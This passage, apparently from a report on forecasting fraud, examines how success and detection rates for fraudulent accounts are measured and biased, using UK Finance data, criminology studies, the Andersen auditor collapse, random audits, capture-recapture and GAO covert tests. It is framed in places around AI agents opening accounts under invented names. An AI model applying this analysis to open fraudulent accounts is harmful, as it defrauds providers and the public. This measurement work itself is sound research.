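A success rate also depends on the unit of counting. Imagine a fraudster who wants ten accounts, makes 50 attempts and gets three. The success rate is 6 percent per attempt, 30 percent per account sought and 100 percent per offender. A forecaster who takes one of these figures from a report without checking the unit could be wrong by a factor of almost 17.

The recording probabilities also depend on the unit. If each fraudulent account has a 30 percent chance of being recorded, independently of the others, an offender with ten such accounts has a 97 percent chance that at least one is recorded. A value of d that is right for accounts would be far too low for offenders, so d, q and r must all refer to the same unit.

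Published figures use several units. UK Finance counts each defrauded card or account as a case, so a person who loses money on two cards counts as two cases. In 2025 its members recorded 248,070 cases of authorised fraud, in which a fraudster tricks the account holder into sending money. Those cases involved 519,433 payments, about two per case. UK Finance also counts a loss in the period when a bank confirms the fraud. Some victims of investment and romance scams take years to realise they have been defrauded, so dividing this year's cases by this year's attempts could mix frauds from different periods.

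UK Finance also measures success in money. In 2025 its members stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, in which someone other than the account holder makes the payment, and lost £703.4 million to it. They therefore stopped about 70 percent of the money that fraudsters tried to take. The share of attempts that succeeded may differ from 30 percent, because payments vary in size. If a bank lets through nine fraudulent payments of £100 and stops one of £2,100, it has prevented 70 percent of the fraud by value, even though nine of the ten attempts succeeded.

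The choice of unit matters most when offenders can try again. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87,

or 87 percent. A low success rate per attempt can therefore go with a high success rate per offender.

The calculation fails if one refusal makes the next more likely. A provider may recognise a device or document that it has already rejected, and companies warn each other. UK Finance reports that its members shared more than 929,000 intelligence records in 2025 and that its intelligence unit returned about 2.8 million compromised card numbers to the banks that had issued them. Suppose the first attempt has a 2 percent chance of success and each refusal cuts the chance for the next attempt by a twentieth. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then 33 percent,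 compared with 87 percent if every attempt had a 2 percent chance. If each refusal halves the chance, the chance of at least one success stays just under 4 percent, however many attempts follow.

Differences between offenders can have a similar effect. A file might record 10,000 attempts by 100 offenders, who made 100 attempts each and succeeded 200 times in total. If all the offenders were equally able, about 87 of them would have succeeded at least once. The 200 successes could also belong to two offenders who succeeded every time, while the other 98 never did. The rate per attempt is 2 percent in both cases, but the rate per offender is about 87 percent in the first and 2 percent in the second. The two cases look the same in a file that doesn't link attempts to offenders, and that link is hard to establish when fraudsters use a new name each time.

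The unit used in a forecast should match the question. The success rate per attempt is right for estimating whether a particular application will succeed. The chance that someone will obtain at least one account within a month concerns the whole series of attempts, so it also depends on how many attempts there are and how much each refusal affects the next.

### Fraud rates from identity-check vendors

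Companies that sell identity and fraud checks publish figures that seem to fill the gap, since they come from the sign-up page itself. For example, the *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) from TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, uses data from more than 40,000 websites and apps. It reports that 8.3 percent of attempts to create an account in 2025 were suspected fraud.

This figure is a share of all applications, including those from honest customers, so it doesn't measure what share of frauds succeeded or failed. It also includes some applications that were not fraudulent. TransUnion counts an attempt as suspected fraud if a client refused it immediately, or ruled against it after an investigation, because it showed signs of fraud or broke company policy. An applicant from a country that the company doesn't serve could break its policy without deceiving anyone. An honest customer whose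 device looks suspicious may also be counted, because a company that refuses someone immediately may never find out whether it was right.

The figure also omits fraudulent applications that passed the check, unless the client investigated later and identified them. Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications and flags 83, of which 30 come from honest customers and 53 from fraudsters. If another 5 fraudsters got through, 5 of 58 succeeded, or 9 percent. If another 40 got through, 40 of 93 succeeded, or 43 percent. The company would report a suspected fraud rate of 8.3 percent in both cases.

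Such a rate can fall while successful fraud rises. TransUnion's rate across all types of transaction fell to 3.8 percent in 2025, the lowest since its series began in 2022. The company suggests that clients may have set their systems to catch larger risks and let more medium-risk transactions through, and that fraudsters may be getting past the checks. Either change would mean fewer flags and more successful fraud. TransUnion advises readers to treat its figures as directional indicators.

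Other vendors' rates for 2025 are quite different. Sumsub's *Identity Fraud Report 2025-2026* gives a global rate of 2.2 percent. According to BetaNews' *One in 25 digital identity checks flagged as fraudulent*, the vendor Veriff flagged 4.18 percent of its checks. These companies have different clients and flagging rules, so the gap between their rates is weak evidence of how common fraud is. News coverage can hide the difference between a flagged check and actual fraud. Biometric Update's *Impersonation, emulators and ecommerce lead sophisticated fraud trends* describes the same one in 25 checks from Veriff as attempts to pose as someone else.

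Shufti's stricter rule, which counts only declined requests with a confirmed fraud, should exclude most honest customers. It still can't produce a success rate, because it leaves out the frauds that passed. A vendor would have to follow up a sample of accepted applicants to find those.

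## How offenders who are caught differ from those who are not

The odds formula can estimate how many successful frauds are missing from a file, but not what they were like. In the earlier example, fraudsters opened 90 working accounts and the provider recorded 27 of them. Suppose 3 of the 27, or 11 percent, stayed open for three months. A forecaster might apply that share to the corrected count of 90 and estimate that 10 did. But the provider may have missed the other 63 because the people who opened them were more careful. If 45 of those stayed open for three months, the true figure is 48 of 90, or 53 percent.

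### A model with two types of offender

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 fraudsters who all start at the same time, 800 are careless and each have a 30 percent chance of being caught in any month. The other 200 are careful and each have a 2 percent chance. Nobody joins the group, gives up or changes type. In the first month, investigators catch 240 careless offenders and 4 careful ones. Careless offenders make up 98 percent of those caught, although they were only 80 percent of the group.

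The group still at large changes in the other direction:

| Months since the start | Careless, at large | Careful, at large | Careful share | Overall chance of detection in the next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 20% | 24% |
| 1 | 560 | 196 | 26% | 23% |
| 3 | 274 | 188 | 41% | 19% |
| 6 | 94 | 177 | 65% | 12% |
| 12 | 11 | 157 | 93% | 4% |

After t months, the ratio of careless to careful offenders at large is

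4 × (0.70/0.98)ᵗ,

so it shrinks by two sevenths every month. After a year, 93 percent of the offenders still at large are careful.

The overall chance of detection in the last column falls from 24 to 4 percent because the careless offenders have gone. A forecaster could easily mistake this for fraudsters learning from experience, but the model includes no learning.

The average detection rate from the first month also overstates detection over the rest of the year. If every offender had a 24.4 percent chance of detection each month, 0.756¹², or 3.5 percent, would remain undetected after 12 months, which is 35 people. In the model, 168 remain.

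In the model, the records become less skewed over time. Over the whole year investigators catch 789 careless offenders and 43 careful ones, so the careless share of those caught falls from 98 to 95 percent. If the model ran for long enough, investigators would catch everyone, and the records would match the original group. Real records stay skewed because some people stop offending before they are caught. In the model, investigators take 50 months on average to catch a careful offender, which leaves plenty of time to retire or find a job.

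The model's percentages are invented, and real offenders don't fall into just two types. But the same effect occurs, to varying degrees, in any group where some members are consistently more likely to be caught than others.

### Interviews in prison and on the street

Criminologists have learned much of what they know about offending from prisoners, who are the easiest criminals to find. In 1967 the American sociologist Ned Polsky argued that researchers should study criminals who were still free, because those in prison were the ones who had failed and were talking in an artificial setting. The first problem could be serious. In the two-type model, a researcher who interviewed everyone caught in the first month would meet 60 careless offenders for each careful one.

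*Snowball's Chance in Hell* (Wright, Decker and colleagues, 1992) showed that researchers could do fieldwork with active offenders, which many criminologists had thought impractical. The team interviewed 105 active burglars in St. Louis and took 70 of them back to the scene of a recent burglary to reconstruct it in detail. Wright and Decker, who based a 1994 book on these interviews, believed that they got more honest answers because they had found the burglars without help from the police, courts or prisons. *Using Offender Interviews to Inform Police Problem Solving*, a POP Center guide for police, also cites some evidence that active offenders behave differently from prisoners and may be more forthright.

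This method has its own bias, however. Wright and Decker's team used snowball sampling, in which each person interviewed introduces the researchers to others. A burglar known to 20 other burglars has ten times as many people who could introduce him as one known to two. A burglar who works alone and tells nobody will never be in the sample, and he may well be the most careful of all. The researchers can't correct for this because there is no list of active burglars to compare the sample with.

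In *Only a matter of time*, Ouellet and Bouchard (2016) accept that their study of prisoners probably exaggerates how fast the risk of arrest grows, but they point out that a sample of active offenders would also be biased towards particular kinds of people. The two groups are also less distinct than they sound, because most prisoners were active offenders not long ago, and a researcher on the street could have interviewed some of them then.

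Neither side of this dispute has much evidence about fraud. The POP Center guide lists five groups in the research on active offenders: drug dealers and users, residential burglars, armed robbers, gang members and gun offenders. Finding offenders by referral would probably work less well for fraudsters who operate online. A burglar needs somewhere to sell what he steals, so at least a few people know what he does, but someone who opens accounts under invented names may not need to tell anybody.

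### What studies of criminal success measured

A few criminologists have asked why some offenders do better than others. They have usually measured success by how much money offenders made or how well they avoided arrest and prison. *Mentors and Criminal Achievement* (Morselli, Tremblay and McCarthy, 2006) looked at both earnings and time in prison.

Ouellet and Bouchard tested the idea that arrested offenders are failed offenders. They drew on interviews from 2000 and 2001 in which inmates of five federal prisons in the Montreal area used a calendar to reconstruct, month by month, the three years before their sentence. The analysis covered 172 men who had made money from property crime, which included fraud, or from market crime such as drug dealing. Ouellet and Bouchard measured competence by each man's average pay-off per crime.

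When a man's pay-off per crime doubled from one month to another, his estimated odds of being under arrest by the end of the month were about 18 percent lower, with other factors held constant. Men whose pay-offs were generally high also had lower odds. Each further month of activity raised a man's odds by about 4 percent.

Pay-off per crime is a rough measure of skill, and Ouellet and Bouchard acknowledge that something they did not measure could explain the link. Each man gave one typical pay-off for each type of crime. Much of the variation in pay-off between months therefore probably came from switching types of crime rather than doing the same crime better. Ouellet and Bouchard also excluded 22 inmates who had been active for less than three months, which may have removed some of the offenders who failed soonest.

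A more basic limitation is that every man in the sample ended up in prison. The study can help explain why some prisoners went longer than others before being caught, but it includes nobody who escaped detection altogether. This may be one reason the differences it found are much smaller than the fifteenfold gap in the two-type model.

*Criminal Achievement, Offender Networks and the Benefits of Low Self-Control* (Morselli and Tremblay, 2004) used the same survey, so its results are not independent evidence. Morselli and Tremblay measured the criminal earnings of 156 inmates over the three years. Drug dealers and others who sold illegal goods or services earned more if they acted as brokers between people who did not know each other. Among men who took from victims, those with less self-control earned more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that careful offenders are the successful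 ones. Offenders with less self-control also had more arrests in Ouellet and Bouchard's simpler models, though not once the models accounted for the types of crime. Whether reckless offenders look successful may therefore depend on whether a study measures earnings or arrests.

Another reason solo fraudsters are missing from this research is that its measure of networks required at least two accomplices. Morselli and Tremblay (2004) explain in *Délinquance, performance et capital social*, a French account of the same work, that they therefore left out 49 inmates who worked alone.

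McCarthy and Hagan (2001), in *When Crime Pays*, avoided relying on prisoners by studying young people on the street. According to UC Davis, McCarthy's university at the time, the study included about 475 homeless youths in Toronto and Vancouver in the summer of 1992, and nearly 60 percent of them had sold drugs at least once since leaving home. The study measured success by income from drug selling. The sellers made about $101 a day, while other homeless youths made $37 a day in legal work. Sellers who specialised, wanted badly to succeed and were willing to work with others earned more, and general competence strengthened the effects of specialising and collaborating.

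Income on a typical day is a poor measure of how long a person can keep offending. Drug selling is also a poor stand-in for fraud, because a drug buyer who got what he paid for has no reason to call the police, whereas a fraud victim who notices the loss may complain. The Quebec research has the same problem, since on average 69 percent of the crimes committed in a month by the men Ouellet and Bouchard studied were market crimes. None of these studies reports separate results for fraud. They support the two-type model's assumption that some offenders run a lower risk of being caught than others, but a forecaster can't use them to estimate how much lower the risk is for careful fraudsters or how many careful fraudsters there are.

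### Computer crime in the courts

Records of computer crime are closer to the cases a forecaster needs. Alice Hutchings, a professor at the University of Cambridge, maintains a list of people whom the UK authorities have arrested, charged or prosecuted for computer crime since 2010. It includes fraud and money laundering linked to computer crime. Hutchings explains in *Cambridge Computer Crime Database* that the list leaves out people arrested in the UK for extradition to another country.

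In *Inside out*, Hutchings and Collier (2019) analysed 702 cases from 2010 to 2018, after removing 34 that had ended in an acquittal or dropped charges. Fraud accounted for 190 of them and money laundering for 98. The offenders' average age was 32, and 82 percent of those whose sex was known were men. In 54 percent of the cases that Hutchings and Collier could classify, the offence needed no particular computer skills.

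Only 23 percent of the cases had an international element, such as a foreign accomplice or victim. That seems low for crimes that anyone can commit across a border. Hutchings and Collier suggest that local cases may be more likely to lead to investigation and prosecution, because international ones require police forces in several countries to cooperate. Nobody knows what share of all computer crime is international, so the strength of this effect is unknown. But a fraudster who targets British companies from a country that does not cooperate with British police is much more likely to stay out of the database than one in Birmingham.

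Police officers and staff made up 51 of the 149 people in the database who had offended in connection with their work. Williamson (2025), in *Police 100 Times More Likely Than Average Person to Be Convicted*, found that they accounted for 42 percent of the database's computer crime convictions for 2024, although they are 0.4 percent of the UK population. Most had looked up information in police systems that they had no right to see.

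Hutchings told Williamson that such abuse does seem common among the police, but that a force can fairly easily investigate how its own staff use its databases. She suspects that a huge amount of similar misuse elsewhere never reaches court, partly because companies don't want their customers to hear about it. A forecaster who took the convictions at face value would conclude that a computer criminal is quite likely to be a police officer.

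Convictions are an equally unreliable guide to offenders' skill. Computer Weekly's *The Computer Misuse Act and the characteristics of convicted hackers* classes only eight of 132 UK cases (6 percent) as highly skilled. Most hackers may be unskilled, but the convictions would look the same if skilled and unskilled hackers were about equally common and the unskilled were 15 times as likely to be convicted, the ratio of the two risks in the model. The eight skilled cases would then represent as many hackers as 120 unskilled ones.

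### Why court files contain so many large frauds

If careless offenders are the easiest to catch, court files should contain many failed frauds. They also contain a disproportionate number of spectacular successes, because a fraud has to seem worth pursuing before it gets to court. A prosecutor with limited staff has good reason to favor cases with large losses and defendants who are within reach rather than abroad.

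Much of this selection probably happens before a prosecutor sees the file. A UK government answer on the website Parallel Parliament states that the Crown Prosecution Service will prosecute any computer crime that investigators refer to it if the case meets the legal test. Victims and police decide which cases reach prosecutors. Hutchings and Collier cite a Swiss survey in which only 29.3 percent of commercial businesses and 9.5 percent of financial ones reported crimes by their employees to the police. Businesses were most likely to report them when they had lost a lot of money.

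If large frauds are more likely to reach court than small ones, the average loss in court files can be far higher than the true average. Suppose there are 1,000 frauds of £500 each and ten of £500,000, and that 1 percent of the small frauds and half of the large ones reach court. The court's files will contain ten small frauds and five large ones, so large frauds will make up a third of the cases but only about 1 percent of all frauds. The average loss in the files will be £167,000, while the true average is about £5,400. Hutchings's database probably exaggerates the average further because it is compiled from news reports and police press releases, and small frauds are rarely reported there.

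Cloud fraud is likely to follow the same pattern. Charles Parks, an American who obtained millions of dollars' worth of cloud computing without paying for it, was a natural target for prosecutors. They probably wouldn't pursue someone who gets $300 of computing power with a stolen card before the provider closes the account, or someone whose card the provider refuses at sign-up. A forecaster who relied on court files could easily overestimate how much a typical cloud fraudster obtains and underestimate how long a careful one can last.

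### People who never try

Even a complete record of fraud attempts would cover only people who chose to try. Many others must have considered fraud and decided that they would fail. Suppose 1,000 people consider opening a fraudulent account, of whom 100 have a 40 percent chance of success and 900 have a 2 percent chance. If everyone judges their own chances correctly and only the first 100 try, 40 succeed and the recorded success rate is 40 percent. If all 1,000 had tried, 58 would have succeeded, or about 6 percent.

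Offenders don't judge their chances of being caught very well, though. Hutchings told Williamson that computer criminals typically believe nobody will detect them. Ouellet and Bouchard cite research in which young offenders who thought their own risk of arrest was lower than other people's were more likely to be arrested. Criminologists call a person's belief in their own ability to succeed at crime "criminal self-efficacy", which *Criminal achievement, criminal self-efficacy, and the criminology of Carlo Morselli* (Brezina and Molinet, 2022) connects with Morselli's work.

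If confidence is unrelated to ability, the people who try are a random sample of the 1,000, and about 6 percent of them succeed. If the 100 most capable people all stay out, perhaps because they have well-paid jobs they don't want to risk, the rate falls to 2 percent. A complete and accurate record of attempts could therefore show a success rate of 40, 6 or 2 percent for the same population, depending only on who decides to try.

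Offenders also choose when to act. In the Quebec interviews, a man's odds of arrest were 38 percent lower in months when he had a legal job. Ouellet and Bouchard suggest that people with another income can wait for opportunities that suit them. They therefore measured the risk of arrest for crimes that offenders had picked and timed themselves. An AI agent's attempts need not be selected this way, because a person can order it to attempt a sign-up whatever its chances of success.

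## Ways of measuring undetected fraud

To use the odds formula, researchers need a value for d, the chance that a successful fraud reaches the records, but they cannot get it from the records themselves. They can look for an event that exposed some suspects to much closer scrutiny than others, investigate a random sample, or compare two lists of offenders. They can also measure a success rate directly by submitting a known number of false applications and counting how many succeed.

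### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

In 2001 Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of America's large listed companies. One was the energy company Enron, which acknowledged that October that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, was looking into its partnerships. The scandal led to Andersen's collapse, and its clients had to find new auditors. The new firms had good reason to examine the accounts they inherited closely, while journalists and short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) looked for similar fraud among Andersen's other clients.

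In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) treated this as a natural experiment, a chance event that divides similar subjects into groups much as a researcher would. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets of more than $750 million. They counted only frauds that had begun by the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody expected Andersen to fall when these frauds began, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them.

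The calculation starts from a rule of probability:

Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) / Pr(caught given fraud).

The true share of companies that commit fraud is the share whose fraud comes to light, which anyone can count, divided by the detection probability, d. If fraud comes to light at 3 percent of companies and d is one in three, the true share is 9 percent.

To find d, Dyck and colleagues assumed that before the collapse, Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies, with probability f. They also assumed that after the collapse, every fraud at a former Andersen client came to light. The share of former clients with a known fraud is then f, and the share of other companies with a known fraud is f × d. Dividing the second share by the first gives d, however common fraud is.

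They did this for four kinds of misconduct. The paper gives a total and a ratio for each, and the separate counts below are calculated from these.

| Misconduct | Cases among 353 former Andersen clients | Cases among 2,404 other companies | Estimate of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor exposed | 7 | 14 | 0.29 |
| Accounts restated for more than a clerical error | 51 | 117 | 0.34 |
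| Securities fraud alleged in class actions | 15 | 48 | 0.47 |
| Accounting cases that the SEC pursued | 13 | 46 | 0.52 |

Their best estimate is 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. It combines only the first two rows, because new auditors are well placed to find false accounts but much less likely to discover that a company secretly fixed prices, which can also lead to a class action. The SEC had little to gain from pursuing cases connected with an audit firm that no longer existed. Combining all four rows gives 0.38.

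In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.39 percent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later led to a class action. Dividing this by 0.332 gives 10.2 percent, with an interval of 7 to 14 percent. This is the basis for the paper's main finding that about one large company in ten commits securities fraud each year.

The 3.39 percent comes from the class actions, but the detection probability of 0.332 comes from the two measures that depend on auditors. Dividing instead by the class actions' own detection probability, 0.47, gives 7.2 percent. Dyck and colleagues think 0.47 is too high, and their argument for the lower probability is fair, but it holds only if class-action frauds are about as hard to find as false accounts.

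### Why one in three is an upper limit

Some frauds at former Andersen clients probably never came to light. The paper cites an estimate that in about a quarter of cases the partner in charge of the audit took the client along to a new firm, and these partners may have been reluctant to expose old mistakes. If only 80 percent of the frauds surfaced, the ratio of 0.33 is d divided by 0.8, so d is about 0.26. Enron also made auditors and regulators more watchful, which would have raised detection at the other companies above its normal level. Both effects mean that fewer than a third of frauds come to light in ordinary times and that more than 10 percent of companies commit them.

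This argument works only if Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other auditors' clients. Dyck and colleagues compared the groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that they were. They repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special attention should have faded, and found no statistically significant difference. For class actions, however, the ratio in the later period was 0.63. With only 53 cases, the test could easily miss a moderate difference.

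Suspicion of former Andersen clients may also have produced more accusations without uncovering more fraud. The securities cases ended in settlements, so no court established that anyone intended to deceive. If lawyers were willing to sue a former Andersen client on weaker evidence, or a nervous new auditor insisted on correcting borderline accounts, the ratio would be too low and the estimate of hidden fraud too high. The paper reduces this problem for some cases by leaving out suits that a court dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million.

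Some of the counts are also very small. If auditors had exposed five frauds at former Andersen clients instead of seven, the estimate in the first row would be 0.41 instead of 0.29. The combined estimate is steadier because it relies mostly on the 168 restatements, though a restatement is not necessarily a fraud.

Other methods give higher estimates of corporate fraud. Dyck and colleagues cite a survey in which 169 finance chiefs estimated that 18 percent of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent performance, and a statistical model with the same result. Another model estimates that 73 percent of chief executives manipulate their accounts and that d is only 0.06. These studies define misconduct differently, so they don't directly contradict each other. But a forecaster who looks up the detection probability for corporate misconduct could find anything from 0.06 to 0.52.

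### Random audits

An organisation that controls its own records can run a random audit whenever it likes, rather than relying on luck to provide a natural experiment. Investigators take a complete list of accounts, benefit claims or tax returns, choose some at random and examine each of those thoroughly. Ordinary investigations begin with a suspicion, so their results mostly describe frauds that look suspicious. Random selection is as likely to pick a careful fraudster's account as a careless one's, so the share of frauds in the sample is a fair estimate of the share in the whole list.

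Suppose customers open 100,000 accounts with a cloud provider in January, and by the end of June the provider has closed 600 of them for fraud. It then investigates a random sample of 2,000 of the remaining 99,400 and finds that 40, or 2 percent, are fraudulent. This implies about 1,990 undetected frauds among the 99,400. The provider has caught 600 of roughly 2,590 frauds, so d is 23 percent. With only 40 frauds in the sample, sampling error alone means the true value could be anywhere between about 19 and 30 percent.

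The result assumes that the auditors recognise every fraud they examine. If they spot only half, about 3,980 frauds remain among the open accounts and d falls to 13 percent. A larger sample won't reveal the error, because the auditors will miss half of the frauds in that sample too.

Auditors can also mistake honest accounts for fraudulent ones. When fraud is rare, even careful auditors can report nearly twice as much as there is. Suppose 1 percent of accounts are fraudulent, and auditors recognise 90 percent of these but also wrongly flag 1 percent of honest accounts. In a sample of 10,000, they would report 189 frauds, of which 90 are real and 99 false, when the true number is 100.

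Tax authorities have long used this method. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2021), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, compared random audits by the US Internal Revenue Service with its targeted investigations. The random audits missed most of the evasion that used offshore accounts or certain kinds of private business. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that people in the bottom half of the income distribution concealed 7 percent of their income and the top 1 percent more than 20 percent. Six percentage points of the figure for the top 1 percent were sophisticated evasion that auditors had failed to detect, even though the taxpayers were selected at random.

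### A benefit programme without an agreed fraud rate

People argue about fraud in the American market for subsidised health insurance without a random sample that both sides accept. Under the Affordable Care Act, the federal government subsidises private insurance that people buy through online marketplaces. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examines the subsidy in *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) and cites an official estimate that the government paid nearly $124 billion for about 19.5 million people in 2024.

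In June 2026 the US health department claimed in a report that 5.6 million people were fraudulently enrolled in Affordable Care Act (ACA) plans in 2025, which would be about a quarter of everyone enrolled. According to CBS News' *RFK Jr., Oz claim fraud crackdown drove ACA enrollment drop* (2026), health policy experts object to several of the report's assumptions, including that every sign-up under a year-round scheme for people with low incomes was potentially fraudulent. The department also says it removed 2.9 million fraudulent enrolments, which equals the whole fall in enrolment in 2026. But customers' average premium payments rose by 58 percent that year, and higher prices also drive out honest customers.

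Searches of the enrolment records give much smaller numbers. GAO found about 58,000 Social Security numbers in the 2023 subsidy data that matched records of deaths, or 0.42 percent of the total. More than 29,000 numbers, or 0.21 percent, had been used for over 365 days of cover in that year. In *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026), GAO also reports that at least 160,000 applications for 2024 had probably been changed without permission. Each search looks for a single sign of fraud, so it misses any fraud without that sign, and it also picks up some typing errors.

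Counting the enrolments that officials cancel is no better as a measure of fraud. Appleby (2026) reports in *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans, Trump Administration Has Added Some* that the government gave few details of how it chose which enrolments to cancel and has since reinstated some of the people it removed.

A random audit could narrow this dispute considerably. A sample of 2,000 enrolments would contain about 500 fraudulent ones if a quarter of all enrolments were fraudulent, and about 20 if the true share were 1 percent. Chance could not plausibly explain a difference that large. The investigators would still have to decide what counts as fraud, since a real person whom a broker enrolled without permission differs from a person who doesn't exist. Only the second case resembles an AI agent opening an account under an invented name.

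### Overlapping lists

Researchers can use the capture-recapture method to estimate how many offenders there are, based on how many appear in both of two separate sets of records. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, tag them, put them back and later catch some more. If a fifth of the second catch have tags, they conclude that the first catch was about a fifth of all the fish.

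Suppose a bank has a list of 400 fraudsters and the police have a list of 300, and 60 names are on both. The bank's list contains 60 of the 300 people on the police list, or 20 percent. If it also contains 20 percent of all fraudsters, there are

400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000

of them. The two lists together name 640 different people, so 1,360 fraudsters are on neither.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other. A table of the same numbers shows how much depends on this:

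| | On the police list | Not on the police list |
|---|---|---|
| On the bank's list | 60 | 340 |
| Not on the bank's list | 240 | Unknown |

If the lists are independent, the number of fraudsters on neither list is 340 × 240 / 60, which is 1,360. If they are not, it is 1,360 × k, where k is the factor by which being on one list multiplies a person's odds of being on the other. If the bank sometimes passes names to the police, k might be 3, which gives 4,080 unseen fraudsters and a total of 4,720. If people on the bank's list tend to stop offending before the police notice them, k might be one third, which gives 453 unseen and a total of 1,093. All three estimates fit the lists equally well, because two lists contain no information about k.

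A third list reduces the problem because researchers can then estimate how strongly each pair of lists is connected, but they still have to assume something about how all three are connected.

Lists can also be dependent without anyone sharing names. In the two-type model, 800 careless offenders each had a 30 percent chance of being caught in a month, and 200 careful ones each had a 2 percent chance. If the bank and the police independently catch people at those rates, each list will have about 244 names, and about 72 will be on both. The formula then gives a total of 826, when the true number is 1,000. Careless offenders make up most of both lists and create a large overlap, so the estimate is close to the number of careless offenders alone and misses most of the careful ones.

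Researchers can apply the same logic to a single list if it shows how often each person was caught. Van der Heijden, Bustami and colleagues (2003) did this in *Point and interval estimation of the population size using the truncated Poisson regression model*, using Dutch police records of people living illegally in four large cities. Of the 1,880 people in the records, police had caught 1,645 once, 183 twice and 52 more often. So few were caught a second time that a great many must never have been caught.

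If everyone in the group had run the same risk of being caught, these counts would imply a population of about 7,100. When the model allowed the risk to vary with characteristics such as age, sex and nationality, the same records gave an estimate of about 12,700, with a confidence interval from roughly 7,200 to 18,200. The second estimate is more believable because people do differ in how likely they are to be caught, but it accounts only for differences the police recorded, and they did not record how careful people were.

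Fraudsters can change their names, which creates a problem that biologists don't have. If the bank and the police know the same man by different names, he counts as two people and the overlap shrinks. Missing 20 of the 60 matches would raise the estimate from 2,000 to 3,000. A fraudster who uses ten invented names may also appear ten times on a single list. Before using the method, an analyst would need a way to link records of the same person.

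### Covert tests with fictitious applicants

All the methods so far start with real frauds and estimate how many are missing. In a covert test, the testers invent the applicants, so they know exactly how many false applications there were and can follow each one. The denominator is therefore complete, and the success rate needs no correction.

GAO has tested the health insurance marketplaces in this way for more than a decade. In October 2024 its investigators applied for subsidised insurance on behalf of four fictitious people, and the federal marketplace approved all four. The government paid insurers about $2,350 a month for them. For 2025 the investigators used 20 fictitious people, including the same four. GAO reports that the marketplace approved 19. The investigators gave up on the other application when the insurance broker they were working with stopped replying. The marketplace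 later cancelled coverage for one of the 19. In September 2025 the other 18 were still insured, and the government was paying more than $10,000 a month for them.

Earlier rounds had similar results. In the test for 2015, GAO made ten applications for subsidised plans. Eight failed the first online identity check, but all ten were later approved. A forecaster who saw only the log of that check would greatly underestimate the applicants' success rate.

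In the test for 2016, the marketplaces approved all 15 applications, but only 12 applicants (80 percent) got insurance. The other three policies never took effect because, according to GAO, the first payments did not go through. The failed payments are probably the most useful detail for anyone interested in cloud accounts, where payment is a separate obstacle. The four successful applicants in late 2024 had nothing to pay because the subsidy covered the whole premium.

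GAO describes its results as illustrative and warns against generalising from them to all enrolments. Even if its 20 applications had been a random sample of all false ones, 19 approvals would be consistent with a true approval rate of anywhere from about 75 percent to almost 100 percent. The sample was not random, because one team of professional investigators designed every application, and real fraudsters may be more or less skilful. The 95 percent approval rate shows that these false applications usually succeeded, but it does not measure how many other people submit false applications.

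### Shell companies and banks

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman ran covert tests on a much larger scale to find out whether firms that set up companies for a fee follow the international rule that they must establish who their customers are. Without this check, a customer can obtain a shell company, which exists only on paper, and use it to hide who owns money or property. Their *Global Shell Games* reports that the original study sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries.

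Some emails suggested a risk of corruption or terrorism, some mentioned the American tax authority, and some offered to pay extra, so the researchers could compare how each detail changed the replies. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014) summarises the findings from more than 3,500 emails. An offer to pay extra made firms less likely to obey the rule. Firms in tax havens obeyed it significantly more often than firms in OECD countries, which are mostly rich. A forecaster who assumed that rich countries have the strictest checks would have predicted the opposite.

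When emails mentioned terrorism or the tax authority, fewer firms offered an anonymous company, but fewer also insisted on proper identification. Both can be true if more firms refused or didn't answer. An unanswered email is hard to interpret, because the firm may have recognised a dangerous customer or the email may have gone to a junk folder. Knowing how many emails were sent doesn't settle whether to count the unanswered ones as failed attempts, and that choice can change the success rate a lot.

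Findley, Nielson and Sharman later tested banks. For *Banking bad?* (2024), they set up their own shell companies and asked for business accounts at all the world's internationally connected banks. Some of the companies looked innocuous, while others suggested corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion. Banks are supposed to examine risky customers more closely, but they treated risky and innocuous companies almost alike in how often they engaged with them, offered their services and properly identified the owners. The amount of money on offer also made little difference.

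Nielson (2021) notes that scholars surveyed by the researchers had predicted the opposite. The researchers favour the explanation that banks follow fixed routines rather than weighing up each customer. If so, expert opinion about how a check ought to work may be a poor substitute for trying it.

The bank study measured whether banks distinguish between risky and innocuous companies, not how many they accept. A bank that rejects every unknown company treats both kinds alike, and so does a bank that accepts them all, so the study doesn't show that banks accept everyone. A forecast of success depends on the acceptance rate.

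Researchers can also use this design to track changes over time. The shell-company test ran in 2011–12 and again in 2020–21, with more than 12,000 requests in total (Findley, Haberly and colleagues, 2022). If the same kind of request gets different replies the second time, the firms have probably changed.

### What approval leaves unmeasured

The experiments on shell companies and banks measured how firms responded to a request. An encouraging reply doesn't show that a stranger could open an account and use it for a month. GAO followed its fictitious people for most of a year, and its most useful figure for a forecaster may be the 18 who still had insurance in September.

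Even that figure comes from a setting where fraud is easier to get away with. A health insurer receives the subsidy from the government, so there are no chargebacks. A customer who rents computing power has to keep paying and use the machines, which gives the provider a record of unusual behaviour to review. A test of a cloud provider would therefore have to run for several months and record when and why each account closed.

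Testers also stay within limits that criminals ignore. They need legal authority or permission, they try not to harm anyone, and they usually stop after a planned number of attempts. A test with one attempt per provider doesn't measure what a persistent offender could achieve.

### Why a detection rate for accounting fraud does not apply to cloud accounts

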